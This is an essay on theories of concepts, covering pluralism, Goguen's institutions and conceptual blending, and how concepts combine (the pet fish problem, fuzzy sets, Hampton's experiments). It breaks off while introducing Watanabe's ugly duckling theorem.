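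*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes how a language model may have either the explanation or the skill without the other. That would be a problem for the view that a single inner item, the concept, is responsible for both. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models have internal structures that work like human concepts, but that their understanding is spread over a "motley mix" of mechanisms. If so, one mechanism might produce the definition of a haiku while another is used to judge poems.

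### One word for several things

People may be divided in a similar way, like the participants in Asplin's study who named an altered raccoon by its looks but used a theory to predict what its young would be like. Pluralists conclude that several accounts of concepts are right at once. Laurence and Margolis propose that a concept has an atomic core, which fixes what it refers to, with a prototype, a theory and perhaps other things attached. The prototype explains quick sorting and the theory explains careful judgement. Laurence and Margolis still have to say which of the things a person knows about birds belong to her concept of a bird.

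The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf proposed in 2009 that the prototype and the theory are each concepts in their own right. On this view, there is no single concept CAT, only several cat-concepts, and people may differ in which ones they have. A prototype taken by itself might leave out a very odd cat that the theory includes, so the two might not refer to quite the same animals. This complicates the natural explanation of why they are all cat-concepts, which is that they all refer to cats.

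Edouard Machery went further in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). He argued that psychologists should use the word "concept" only if it names a natural kind, a class whose members share many properties that scientists can discover, beyond those that put them in the class. Gold is a standard example, since samples picked out by their colour and weight turn out to share many other properties. Machery holds that prototypes, exemplars and theories don't share enough to form a natural kind, because they store different information and people use them in different processes. A psychologist who found out how prototypes work would therefore learn little about theories, and she would do better to drop "concept" and say which of the three she means.

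James Hampton and others replied that this standard for keeping a word is too strict. "Concept" may name a functional kind, whose members do the same job in different ways, and be useful in psychology for that reason. Biologists still talk about wings, although a bird's wing and a fly's have little in common beyond their function. Weiskopf argued that concepts are a natural kind even by Machery's standard.

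The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks the common job of concepts could be to act as an interface between general reasoning, which can combine any concept with any other, and more specialised stores of information, such as what things look like or how they feel. On this account, it doesn't matter much that the stores differ, because the concept gives reasoning access to them.

This side of the argument seems stronger. Someone might glance at a whale and take it for a fish, then remember that it breathes air and change her mind. She has used a prototype to reach the first answer and a theory to reach the second. She can correct herself only if both answers are about the same thing, and a psychologist who drops the word "concept" will need another word for what connects them. Machery's advice is still good for reporting experiments, where it often matters which of the three a participant was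 using.

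## Goguen's unified theory of concepts

Pluralists accept several separate accounts of concepts, but Joseph Goguen, a computer scientist at the University of California at San Diego, tried to unify the formal accounts in a single mathematical framework in his 2005 conference paper "What Is a Concept?". He included Wille's tables of things and attributes, Gärdenfors's geometric spaces, and John Sowa's lattice of theories, which arranges sets of axioms from general to specific. He also included Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman's information flow theory, which covers translations between different ways of classifying things. From linguistics he took Gilles Fauconnier's mental spaces, which are small collections of symbols and facts that people assemble as they think and talk, and Fauconnier and Mark Turner's theory that people get new ideas by blending these spaces.

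Goguen thought that Sowa's and Wille's theories work well partly because they leave out the difficult features of everyday concepts. These concepts are often vague or ambiguous, their use depends on context, and they change over time.

His case study was the word "category", whose meaning changed as it passed between communities. For Aristotle, the categories were the most general things one can say about anything, such as what it is, how big it is and where it is. Kant used the word for the basic concepts that the mind brings to experience. In 1945 the mathematicians Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane borrowed it for a collection of mathematical objects together with the mappings between them. Psychologists such as Rosch use it for a group of things that people treat as alike. A concept's importance can also vary between communities, even when its definition stays much the same. According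 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, category theory (the study of these mathematical categories) has a major place in theoretical computer science, but its importance in traditional mathematics remains controversial.

Goguen had collected other evidence of this kind a year earlier, in *Ontology, Society, and Ontotheology*. Someone who writes down Balinese music in Western notation may conclude that its scales are faulty, but they are correct according to Balinese musicians' own theory. Under apartheid, South African officials changed one jazz musician's racial classification five times. Goguen concluded that classifications are social products, and that mathematical theories are too, because people construct them for particular tasks.

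Goguen used category theory, one of the most abstract branches of mathematics. He thought its abstractness was an advantage because it brings in few assumptions about what concepts are made of. He added that any description made with it is still an imperfect representation, useful for some purposes and not others.

### Truth under a change of vocabulary

Goguen's main tool was the institution, an abstract definition of a logic that he and Rod Burstall introduced in the late 1970s. Computer scientists were using more and more logics to write exact specifications for programs, and Goguen and Burstall wanted to prove results for all of them at once. The name was partly a joke about their colleagues, who were building social institutions around each logic, with conferences and user groups.

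An institution has four parts:

- signatures, which are vocabularies of symbols, and translations from one signature to another;
- for each signature, a set of sentences;
- for each signature, a collection of logical models, the structures in which those sentences are true or false;
- for each signature, a relation of satisfaction, written M ⊨ e, which holds when the sentence e is true in the logical model M.

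The definition leaves open what sentences and logical models are. It requires only that they behave properly when the vocabulary changes. A translation φ from a signature Σ to a signature Σ′ turns each sentence e of Σ into a sentence φ(e) of Σ′. It also turns each logical model M′ of Σ′ into a logical model φ(M′) of Σ, in the opposite direction. The satisfaction condition is that, for every such e and M′,

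M′ ⊨ φ(e) exactly when φ(M′) ⊨ e

Suppose a British wildlife charity uses the words "bird" and "hen", and a German one uses "Vogel", "Huhn" and "Ente" (duck). The translation sends "bird" to "Vogel" and "hen" to "Huhn", so "every hen is a bird" becomes "jedes Huhn ist ein Vogel". A logical model of the German vocabulary specifies which animals each word applies to. Dropping "Ente" and relabelling the other two words turns it into a model of the English vocabulary. This conversion goes from German to English, the opposite direction to the translation of sentences, because a German model contains everything needed to build an English one, while an English model doesn't specify which birds are ducks. The English sentence is true in the converted model exactly when the German sentence is true in the original, as the condition requires.

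A careless translation can break the condition. Suppose the German charity also records bats, and someone converts its records by leaving the bats out. "Everything has feathers" is then true of the converted records, but its word-for-word translation is false of the originals. Translating the sentence as "every bird has feathers" restores the condition.

A translation can meet the condition and still be a poor one. Suppose someone translates both "wild bird" and "poultry" as "bird", losing the distinction between them. The sentence "this is poultry and not a wild bird" becomes "this is a bird and not a bird", which is never true. Converting records from the one-word vocabulary back to the two-word one makes every bird both poultry and a wild bird, so the original sentence is false there too, and the condition is met. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same example in symbols.

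### Formal concepts in any logic

Within one signature, Goguen used two maps like the operators of formal concept analysis. For a set T of sentences, T* is the collection of logical models in which every sentence of T is true. For a collection V of logical models, V* is the set of sentences that are true in all of them. A formal concept is again a pair (T, V) with T* = V and V* = T, so each side determines the other.

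Going from T to its logical models and back gives T**, which contains T and everything that follows from it. For instance, if T contains "every animal with feathers lays eggs" and "the robin has feathers", T** also contains "the robin lays eggs". Repeating the process adds nothing, for the same reason as in Wille's tables.

Formal concept analysis is the case with a single fixed signature. The columns of the table are the sentences, the rows are the logical models, and a cross means that the column's sentence is true in the row's logical model. The satisfaction condition holds trivially because the vocabulary never changes. Goguen therefore added to Wille's theory a choice of logics and a way to move between vocabularies.

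In most logics, a logical model is a whole situation with many animals in it, rather than one animal. The extension of the concept BIRD can contain birds only if each animal is treated as a small logical model of its own, as in the table.

The problem of hearts and kidneys remains, because two sentences that are true in exactly the same logical models always belong to the same closed sets. Goguen's version at least starts from sets of sentences that need not be closed. For triangles, "it has equal sides" and "it has equal angles" start as different sets of sentences and become the same set once we add their consequences.

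### Rivers and fleuves

Goguen illustrated formal concepts with the words for flowing water in two languages. English speakers distinguish a river from a stream by size. In French, a *fleuve* flows into the sea and a *rivière* flows into another river. The Mississippi is large and flows into the sea, the Ohio is large and flows into the Mississippi, and the Captina is a creek that flows into the Ohio.

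| | river | stream | fleuve | rivière |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | × | | × | |
| Ohio | × | | | × |
| Captina | | × | | × |

No word-for-word translation between the languages fits these three. Translating "river" as "fleuve" excludes the Ohio, and translating it as "rivière" excludes the Mississippi. Putting all four words into one signature avoids the problem.

Three waterways can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and seven of these are closed:

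| Waterways | Words that apply to all of them |
|---|---|
| Mississippi, Ohio, Captina | (none) |
| Mississippi, Ohio | river |
| Ohio, Captina | rivière |
| Mississippi | river, fleuve |
| Ohio | river, rivière |
| Captina | stream, rivière |
| (none) | river, stream, fleuve, rivière |

The remaining group is the Mississippi and the Captina. No word applies to both, so the set of words they share is empty. Every waterway in the table meets an empty list of conditions, so the round trip adds the Ohio to the group.

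The Ohio forms a formal concept by itself, although neither language has a word for a large waterway that flows into another. Combining two vocabularies can thus produce concepts that neither had.

These concepts also determine which sentences are true in which logical models. In *Conceptua*, Kent (2018) describes truth in any institution as passing through the lattice of closed theories. Each logical model has a formal concept whose sentences are all those true in that model, and each sentence has a formal concept whose logical models are all those in which it is true. A sentence e is true in a model M (M ⊨ e) exactly when M's concept is the same as e's or below it. For example, "The Ohio is a river" is true because the concept of the Ohio alone is below the concept of the Ohio and the Mississippi.

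The count of seven depends on the logic. If the sentences may contain "or", then "it is a fleuve or a stream" is true of the Mississippi and the Captina but not of the Ohio, so all eight groups are closed. In general, if each thing has a description that fits nothing else, joining these descriptions with "or" makes any finite group a formal concept. Lotze's objection that there are too many concepts then applies again.

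Gärdenfors's convex regions also depend on which sentences are allowed. If the things are points in a space and each sentence places a point on one side of a flat boundary, the closure of a finite group of points is its convex hull. If sentences can also use "or", they can join two separate regions, as in "too cold or too hot", and closed sets need not be convex. The choice of sentences thus decides what counts as a concept, but Goguen's theory works for any logic, so it can't explain why one choice is better than another.

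### Two monks on one path

Fauconnier's mental spaces are symbolic, and Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces are geometric. Goguen unified them by treating the geometric spaces as logical models of the symbolic ones. A mental space is then a small theory, with names for a few things and sentences relating them. A frame, in Goguen's sense, consists of the sentences and logical models of one signature and the truth relation between them. In *Institutions*, Goguen notes that this approach requires extending theories beyond ordinary logic to include continuous mathematics, such as derivatives.

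His example was a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A Buddhist monk sets out at sunrise and climbs a narrow mountain path to a temple, arriving before sunset. He varies his speed and stops to rest along the way. A few days later he sets out at sunrise and walks back down the same path, again varying his speed and stopping to rest. Is there a place on the path that he passes at the same time of day on both trips?

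Schorlemmer and Plaza (2019), in *A Uniform Model of Computational Conceptual Blending*, quote a young woman's account of solving the monk riddle, published by Arthur Koestler. She kept picturing the monk going up until she saw a second, more transparent monk coming down, and realised that the two must meet. Fauconnier and Turner describe this as a blend of two mental spaces. The blend merges the two paths into one and the two days into one, but the monk appears in it as two people.

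The symbolic part of the blend, in which one monk goes up and another comes down on the same day, doesn't imply that they meet. The geometric part does. Let time run from 0 at sunrise to 1 at sunset, and measure the monk's position from 0 at the foot of the path to 1 at the temple. If he arrives early, count him as staying where he arrived. His position at time t is u(t) on the way up and d(t) on the way down, so

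u(0) − d(0) = 0 − 1 = −1

u(1) − d(1) = 1 − 0 = 1

The difference changes continuously from −1 to 1, so at some time it must be 0, and then the two monks are in the same place.

The proof makes some of the puzzle's assumptions explicit. The monk must move continuously, because if he could vanish and reappear further along, he might never meet his double. The path must be narrow enough to treat as a line, because two people crossing an open mountainside could miss each other. His speed and his rests make no difference. If he never turns back on either trip, he and his double meet at only one place, although they might both rest there for a while. In a follow-up paper, *Mathematical models of cognitive space and time*, Goguen (2006) looks for the fewest assumptions that lead to the conclusions people reach.

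This example is a good argument for frames because it needs both the symbolic and the geometric parts. But it explains why the woman's answer was right better than it explains how she found it. She said she had tried "this and that" and was fed up before the image of the second monk came to her, and the mathematics doesn't explain why it came.

### Houseboats and boathouses

A blend can combine two spaces in more than one way. Goguen (2001), in *Notation for Conceptual Blending*, worked through the example of "house" and "boat" in OBJ, a language for writing exact specifications, whose software caught some of his mistakes. In one space, a resident lives in a house and the house is on land. In the other, a passenger rides in a boat and the boat is on water. A third space, the generic space, contains what they have in common:

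| Generic space | House | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| object | house | boat |
| person | resident | passenger |
| use | live in | ride in |
| medium | land | water |

The standard way to merge structures in category theory is the pushout, which keeps everything from both spaces and identifies only the items that the generic space matches. Goguen left "medium" out of the generic space because including it would make land and water the same thing, which is inconsistent with his data. The merged space has one object, which is both a house and a boat, and one person, who lives in it and rides in it. It also keeps both facts about location, so the object is on land and on water. This is Goguen's amphibious recreational vehicle, not a houseboat or a boathouse.

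Getting a houseboat requires dropping the fact that the house is on land. A boathouse differs more from the pushout, because the house and the boat remain separate and the boat replaces the resident. The generic "object" would have to become the boathouse by one route and the boat by the other. Goguen also had to declare objects a kind of person so that the software would accept a boat as the resident of a house. Reversing the roles gives a boat that carries houses, such as one that ferries prefabricated houses to an island.

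A pushout could still produce a boathouse if the generic space had a single item that matched the resident with the boat. But whoever wrote that generic space would already need to know that people keep boats in boathouses.

Schorlemmer and Plaza give three reasons why pushouts are unsuitable for blends. A pushout carries over everything in the original spaces, while people carry over only some of it. People also often add something new, as the woman did when she thought of the monks meeting. Finally, a given generic space has only one pushout, apart from differences in naming, while people can find several blends.

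Goguen's alternative was the 3/2-pushout, which allows mappings to leave some items out and orders the mappings by quality. Two routes from the generic space to the blend can differ, as long as one is at least as good as the other in this order. He called any space that meets this weaker requirement a "blendoid". Even an empty space qualifies, because it preserves nothing on which the routes could differ. A blend is a blendoid that can't be improved in how much it preserves and how far the routes agree. There can be several blends, and Goguen mentions 44 less obvious ones for "house" and "boat" besides the four described here.

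Goguen was excited that the blends that seemed purest were also those whose routes agreed best. But nobody had measured how pure the blends seem to people, and he had to correct an earlier paper that had ranked the amphibious vehicle below the other three. It does very well on the corrected ranking, yet few people have any use for the concept, so purity in this sense doesn't explain why "houseboat" and "boathouse" became ordinary words.

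Schorlemmer and Plaza propose a method that is easier to program. It drops facts from the original spaces, then merges the spaces in the ordinary way. For example, dropping "the house is on land" and taking the pushout gives the houseboat. They prove that their blends, which they call amalgams, are essentially equivalent to Goguen's when the mappings from the generic space leave nothing out. A person or program still has to choose which facts to drop.

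### Values and the real world

Goguen thought that this decision depends partly on people's values. *A Distributed Integration Approach to Learning* describes values as preferences and represents them by ordering the items in a space by importance. Mappings and blends should preserve this ordering as far as possible. For instance, the blend in "my love is a rose" will probably leave out fertiliser and insects and may keep the perfume or the thorns. An ordering that puts perfume above fertiliser would help to explain this.

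The ordering would explain more if someone could work it out without first looking at which blends people accept. It also leaves out why people have these preferences and who gets to impose them. Each of the jazz musician's successive classifications could be part of a consistent theory, and a change from one to another would look like any other change of theory, though it might have affected where he could live.

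Goguen's formal theory captures other parts of his social account better. Different communities can have different signatures, and translations can connect an old vocabulary with a new one. He used fuzzy sets for some kinds of vagueness, including in his treatment of "pet fish", and other researchers have extended institutions to logics with more than two truth values. He also drew on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign has meaning only through an interpretation, which takes account of context. Satisfaction in an institution likewise involves three things, since a sentence is true in a logical model relative to a signature. But this captures only a limited part of context, because a signature can represent the words available to apartheid officials but not the circumstances in which they used them.

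Goguen raised a similar difficulty about symbol grounding, the problem of how a computer's symbols can refer to things in the world. He criticised computer ontologies, which are sets of logical axioms relating a list of terms, for capturing only the relations between the terms. An ontology may include the axiom that all humans are mammals, but this doesn't connect "human" with people or "mammal" with animals. He thought neural networks had not solved the problem either.

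Frames were meant to connect words with perception. Goguen imagines a child whose mother says "Now we sit in our highchair" as she lifts him into it, and who later meets a potty chair and his mother's chair. Each experience adds to a frame that includes how chairs look and feel, what people do with them, and his love for his mother. Goguen calls the example speculative, but it is a believable account of learning, and the resulting frame contains much more than a definition of a chair.

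In this story, however, the mother, the highchair and the child's love for her provide the grounding, and the mathematics contains only representations of them. A logical model is a mathematical structure, even when its points stand for colours or positions. In Putnam's thought experiment, Oscar and his twin could have the same frame for water, although the liquid is H₂O where one lives and XYZ where the other does. Replacing "house" and "boat" throughout with two meaningless strings also wouldn't affect any of the formal results. Goguen himself makes this point about names, and adds that his formal descriptions don't try to capture human meaning in any deep sense.

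### What the theory is good for

Goguen stated in 2005 that his theory was not empirical and that he had no final answer to what a concept is. This fits his view that people build formalisms for particular tasks. Because the theory isn't empirical, Rosch's or Keil's experiments can't count for or against it. Explaining why people classify robins as birds faster than penguins still requires prototypes, exemplars or something similar, and Goguen's theory gives no reason to prefer one of these over another. It also barely addresses Fodor's view, since a symbol without any sentences about it is only an entry in a signature.

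Unification is most useful for comparing theories and for proving a result once instead of many times. For example, it shows that Wille's closed sets and Gärdenfors's convex regions can both result from restricting what sentences can express, which is hard to see when one theory is about tables and the other about distances. A result about closure in institutions holds for every logic that fits the definition. According to critics mentioned by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition is so general that it admits examples that hardly look like logics. Logicians who work on proofs have also complained that it favours truth over proof, though José Meseguer added proofs to institutions in 1989.

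Goguen and Robert Kent, who works on knowledge representation, influenced each other. *Information Integration, Databases and Ontologies*, a page about Goguen's research, credits Kent with leading the way in combining information flow with formal concept analysis. Kent used institutions to relate ontologies to each other. *Semantic Integration in the Information Flow Framework* (2018) keeps only the sentences from each pair, so a formal concept is just a closed theory. No information is lost, because the sentences determine the logical models.

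Oliver Kutz and colleagues applied Goguen's theory of blending to ontologies, and Răzvan Diaconescu extended institutions to cover 3/2-pushouts. Schorlemmer and Plaza value the theory because it unites several accounts of concepts and works with any logic, but they criticise it for being abstract and offering few concrete algorithms. They also note that software exists for ordinary pushouts but not for the ordered mappings that Goguen's version requires. This is a fair criticism of the general theory, although Goguen and his colleague Fox Harrell did have a program that blended simple spaces to make metaphors for poems. Schorlemmer and Plaza's own approach led to Cobble, a concept-inventing prototype that came out of the European research project COINVENT.

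Institutions have had more practical success in combining ontologies, where they are central to a standard from the industry body OMG. The mathematics doesn't connect words with the world, but that matters less here because the people who use the records can do so themselves. Goguen thought ontologies had promise in well-understood areas, such as the dealings between a car manufacturer and its suppliers, but warned that managers and engineers often expected too much of them elsewhere.

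## How concepts combine

Someone has to choose which facts to keep in each of Goguen's blends, but people understand most new phrases without making such a choice. A reader who has never seen the phrase "blue apple" knows at once what would count as one. Philosophers explain this by compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts in a different arrangement, and anyone who understands one can understand the other. If meaning depended on anything else, people would have to learn that extra information separately for each phrase, and there are too many phrases for that.

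The rule for combining concepts isn't always simple. The extension of "carnivorous mammal" is the overlap between carnivorous things and mammals. But Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, points out that a large ant is smaller than a small elephant, so large ants aren't the overlap of ants with a fixed set of large things. An ocean drive isn't both an ocean and a drive. Psychologists have mostly studied phrases whose extension should be the overlap, and theories of concepts disagree even about these.

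### A guppy in a bowl

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a poor example of a pet and of a fish but a good example of a pet fish. This is a problem for the view that the concepts PET and FISH are prototypes, because typicality in the combination doesn't seem to come from typicality in the parts. A definition of PET FISH avoids the problem because it would consist of the conditions for being a pet and the conditions for being a fish.

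Prototype theorists had hoped that fuzzy sets would supply the missing rule for combining concepts. In a fuzzy set, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, each thing belongs to some degree between 0 and 1. The usual rule for "and" takes the lower of two degrees. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.4 and a fish to degree 0.5, then it is a pet fish to degree 0.4, which is no higher than its degree for "pet" or for "fish". Multiplying the degrees, another common rule, gives 0.2.

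Goguen also took the lower degree, but allowed the result to be rescaled. If the best pet fish scores 0.5, dividing every score by 0.5 raises that fish to 1 and the guppy to 0.8. Rescaling has some merit, because a person who rates a guppy as a pet fish presumably compares it with other pet fish, and few of those are much like a dog or a cod.

The same rescaling fails for "apple that is not an apple", which nothing could be. In fuzzy set theory, something that is an apple to degree 0.5 is also a non-apple to degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A fruit halfway between an apple and a pear would therefore score 0.5 for the whole phrase, the highest possible score, since raising one degree lowers the other. Dividing by 0.5 makes this fruit a perfect case of an apple that is not an apple. The best score for "pet fish" was also 0.5, so the degrees alone don't distinguish a combination whose members are unusual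 from one that can't have any. Excluding contradictory phrases from rescaling therefore requires knowing what the words mean.

### Brown apples

The guppy was only Osherson and Smith's intuition, so Smith and Osherson, in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*, collected ratings. They used 48 pictures. One group of 20 people rated how well each picture fitted an adjective such as "brown", a second group rated how well it fitted a noun such as "apple", and a third rated it against the two words together. They chose adjectives that count for the noun, against it or neither way, and these are the average ratings out of 10 for pictures that showed what the adjective described:

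| Kind of phrase | Adjective | Noun | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsliced apple | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| red apple | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| brown apple | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

In every row the combination scores higher than the lower of its parts, by almost 5 points in the last row. Multiplying the two ratings, a rule Smith and Osherson credit to a 1969 paper by Goguen, would give an even lower score than taking the lower rating. Averaging gives about 5.2 for the brown apple. Taking the higher rating works fairly well for the first two rows but fails for the third, and it would leave no obvious rule for "or". Rescaling could produce 8.52 if the lower of the two ratings for the best possible brown apple were about 4.2, but nobody had a way to calculate that figure beforehand.

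Fuzzy rules do better when they join whole statements. Hampton reports in *The combination of prototype concepts* that a 1977 study by Gregg Oden found these rules could predict how true people judged sentences like "a penguin is a bird and a tomato is a fruit" to be. Whether a penguin is a bird has nothing to do with tomatoes, whereas being brown affects how good an example of an apple something is.

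Hampton proposes that people combine the attributes of the two concepts, not the degrees to which something fits each one. Pets are typically furry and live in the home, and fish are typically scaly and live in the wild. Nothing can have all four attributes at once, so people keep "scaly" and "lives in the home" and drop "furry" and "lives in the wild". A guppy has only half the attributes of each original prototype but all the attributes of the combined one.

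On these four attributes, a wolf, which is furry and lives in the wild, also has half the attributes of a pet and half those of a fish. Any rule that uses only the degrees to which an animal is a pet and a fish must therefore give the wolf and the guppy the same score for "pet fish", whether it takes the minimum, multiplies, rescales or combines them in some other way. More attributes, such as gills, would separate these two animals, but other pairs could still tie.

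### Sports that are games

People do not always treat a combined category as the overlap of its parts, even when they judge membership rather than typicality. This is a problem for fuzzy-set accounts. In 1988, Hampton gave 36 people a list of 43 recreational activities and asked them whether each was a sport and whether each was a game. Four weeks later, the same people judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They included in the combined category 25% of the games they had said were not sports, and 54% of the sports they had said were not games. *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions* gives the example of chess, which people accept as a sport which is also a game but not as a sport.

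People may have changed their minds over the four weeks, but random changes would also have led them to reject activities they had earlier placed in both categories, and they did this only 11% of the time. The effect stayed the same when Hampton added activities to the second list so that half the right answers would be "yes" instead of a quarter. It also appeared with six other pairs, including pets which are birds. People make a similar mistake with "or". In another of his studies, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half called it a vegetable, but 90% agreed that it was a fruit or a vegetable.

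If people pooled the attributes of two concepts when combining them, they would accept some things as examples of the combination but not of one of the concepts. Suppose sports involve exercise, training and physical skill, games involve rules, competition and fun, and something needs two of the three attributes to count as either. It then seems natural to require four of the six for a sport that is a game. Chess has four (training, rules, competition and fun), so it would count as a sport that is a game, but it would not count as a sport because it has only one of the three sport attributes.

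Raising the threshold to five would exclude chess, but it would also exclude an activity with two attributes from each list, which is both a sport and a game. So no threshold for the pooled total picks out exactly the activities that are both. A definition avoids the problem because it requires every attribute, and an activity with all six must have all three from each list.

Osherson and Smith thought these consequences counted against prototypes as a full account of concepts. They suggested that concepts combine through a core of defining attributes, while prototypes only determine which members are typical. This would keep people's reasoning consistent, but it requires SPORT to have such a core. In 2015 the English Bridge Union went to court because Sport England, which decides which sports can get lottery grants, would not recognise bridge as a sport. Hampton describes lawyers on both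 sides looking for a definition that would include or exclude bridge. They probably would not have needed to look for one if every speaker already had the same core in mind.

Another defence of the overlap rule is that "sport" changes its meaning in the phrase "games which are sports". Someone asked about the phrase may take it to mean games that people treat as sports, and so include chess because it has clubs, training and championships. This is plausible for some of the answers, and the rule would still hold for each sense of "sport". But a defender of the rule must then explain what changes the meaning, and the obvious candidate is the word "games".

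### Fodor's conclusion

Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore thought that the argument from pet fish was decisive. According to the standard objection, as stated in *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996), concepts must be compositional because people can form endlessly many of them, but prototypes aren't compositional, so concepts can't be prototypes. Fodor had also argued that some combinations have no prototype. For example, everyone understands the phrase "bird that someone saw on a Tuesday", though presumably no bird is typical of that category.

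In Fodor's view, the concept BLUE APPLE is just the symbols BLUE and APPLE in the right arrangement. A person can infer from it only that a blue apple is blue, that it is an apple, and whatever those two facts imply, such as that it isn't red. Anything else people expect of blue apples comes from their knowledge of the world, which they consult afterwards.

Prototype theorists answered by describing how prototypes could combine. In *Combining Prototypes* (1988), Smith, Osherson and two colleagues proposed that an adjective changes one dimension of the noun's prototype. "Brown" sets the colour of APPLE to brown, gives colour more weight, and leaves the other dimensions unchanged. A brown apple then matches BROWN APPLE in shape, skin and colour, but matches APPLE only in shape and skin. The proposal needs exceptions for familiar phrases such as "cooking apple", and for adjectives such as "glass"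 that change much more than one dimension, since a glass apple has no peel and isn't crunchy.

Hampton's proposal is for two nouns. Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, set out its steps:

1. Pool the attributes of both concepts.
2. Keep any attribute that is necessary for either one, such as gills for fish.
3. Give each other attribute the average of its two weights, counting 0 where a concept lacks it.
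4. Drop the attributes whose weight is now low.
5. Use general knowledge to remove attributes that clash and to add others that make sense of the combination.
6. Add attributes from any examples that come to mind.

Only the first four steps rely entirely on the two prototypes, so Fodor could object that the parts no longer determine the whole in the last two. When Hampton asked people to list and rate attributes, they said that pet birds live in cages and talk, though they had listed neither attribute for pets or for birds. They also dropped "cuddly" and "flies south in winter". Still, an attribute's rated importance for the two parts predicted its importance for the combination with a correlation of about 0.8, even though the ratings had a reliability of only about 0.85. Most of the combined prototype therefore comes from its parts. In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and Jönsson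 concede that prototypes are not strictly compositional but argue that they can still explain the same things.

### Baby ducks have webbed feet

Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don’t even make good defaults*, took prototype models to assume that a combination keeps the noun's attributes unless something speaks against them, and set out to show that people don't reason this way. They wrote 40 sentences about things that are typically true of some kind of thing, and made three further versions of each by adding one adjective typical of the kind, one untypical adjective or two untypical ones. The untypical adjectives were supposed to have no bearing on the rest of the sentence. People rated how likely each sentence was to be true, from 1 to 10. Jönsson and Hampton (2011), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, repeated the experiment with 29 students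 in London. The averages for each version were:

| Example of the version | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

The effect is real, but the second row is a reason to interpret it carefully. Ducks quack, so hardly anyone can believe that quacking ducks are less likely than ducks in general to have webbed feet. The sentence probably just sounds odd, as if the speaker were hinting that other ducks lack webbed feet.

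Jönsson and Hampton reply that neither proposal requires the noun's attributes to keep their full weight in the combined concept. If colour counts for more in BROWN APPLE, the other attributes count for relatively less. Hampton's averaging also halves the weight of an attribute that only one of the two concepts has, unless that attribute is necessary.

Jönsson and Hampton also tested this more directly by showing people two versions of a sentence side by side and asking whether one was more likely to be true. People judged them equally likely in 69% of cases with a typical adjective, 61% with an untypical one and 60% with two. When people preferred the plain sentence, they usually said that it was a more sensible thing to say, or gave a reason from what they knew, such as that unripe peaches are less juicy. Fewer than one comparison in ten showed a loss of confidence that neither kind of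 reason explained.

So people do mostly carry the noun's attributes over. Attributes that people rated higher for the plain noun also tended to get higher ratings when the noun had an untypical adjective (correlations of 0.41 and 0.45), as one would expect if people start from the noun's prototype. But an atomist can accept this too, because a person could form BABY DUCK out of two symbols and then consult what she knows about ducks. Jönsson and Hampton complain that this only moves the problem to a later stage. They are right that the later stage still needs explaining, but that doesn't show there is no earlier stage where the symbols are combined.

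Another of their findings is harder for Fodor's side to explain. When people had a preference, they thought it more likely that all strawberries have seeds than that all Lithuanian strawberries do. If all strawberries have seeds, Lithuanian ones must too, and a person whose concept LITHUANIAN STRAWBERRY visibly contains STRAWBERRY ought to notice. People apparently judge even sentences with "all" by how closely the thing described resembles a typical case. But people could still have concepts that combine properly and reason badly with them.

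### A symbol with a prototype attached

If a concept is a symbol with a prototype attached, as Laurence and Margolis propose, only the symbols have to combine. Someone who has never seen or heard of a pet fish can understand the phrase from PET and FISH, and learn about bowls and guppies later. This seems the best answer to Fodor's argument, because it separates understanding a phrase from knowing what the things it describes are typically like. Compositionality can then hold even if a person's prototype for "pet fish" comes partly from visits to pet shops.

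This account fits Hampton's results less well. If the symbol SPORT settles what is a sport, then people who accept chess as a sport which is a game, but not as a sport, are wrong about one of the two, and people often make such mistakes. The prototype attached to the symbol would explain why. But then the prototype would mostly determine what people put in the combination, and the symbol would contribute only the standard by which their answers count as wrong.

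### Combining scores in a program

Anyone writing a program to find photographs of pet fish by scoring separate concepts has to choose between these positions. If PET and FISH have definitions, a guppy is fully a pet and fully a fish. Low scores then reflect only the program's uncertainty, and with better detectors a simple "and" should be enough. If the scores measure likeness to a prototype, better detectors won't help, because a guppy is an atypical pet and an atypical fish, and accurate scores for both will still be low. The program would need the underlying scores for features such as "scaly" and "lives in the home". An atomist would use "pet" and "fish" as plain labels to decide what counts as a pet fish, and train a separate score on examples to recognise typical ones.

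To test whether a formula can predict how people rate examples of "pet fish" from the scores for "pet" and "fish", researchers can collect photographs that match in their score for "pet" and in their score for "fish", then ask people how good an example of a pet fish each one shows. If the ratings differ a great deal, as they would for the guppy and the wolf, no formula applied to the two scores can match them.

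Researchers could also ask a language model Hampton's questions about sports and games, but the answers would be harder to interpret. A model trained on human writing may classify chess as "a sport which is a game" only because people write as if it were one, whether or not anything inside the model works like a prototype.

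## What makes one grouping better than another, and whether minds and machines share them

The rules for combining concepts produce far more concepts than people need. PET and FISH can be combined into PET FISH, but just as easily into PET OR FISH BUT NOT BOTH, which includes dogs and sharks but not goldfish, and which hardly anyone has a use for. The members of a good grouping seem to have more in common, but in 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting shared attributes can't explain why one grouping is better than another unless someone has already decided which attributes matter.

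### The ugly duckling

Watanabe's theorem takes its name from Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Suppose that there are only three things, the swans A and B and the duckling D. To avoid favouring any attribute, count every possible group of the three as one attribute, which its members have and the others lack. There are eight groups:

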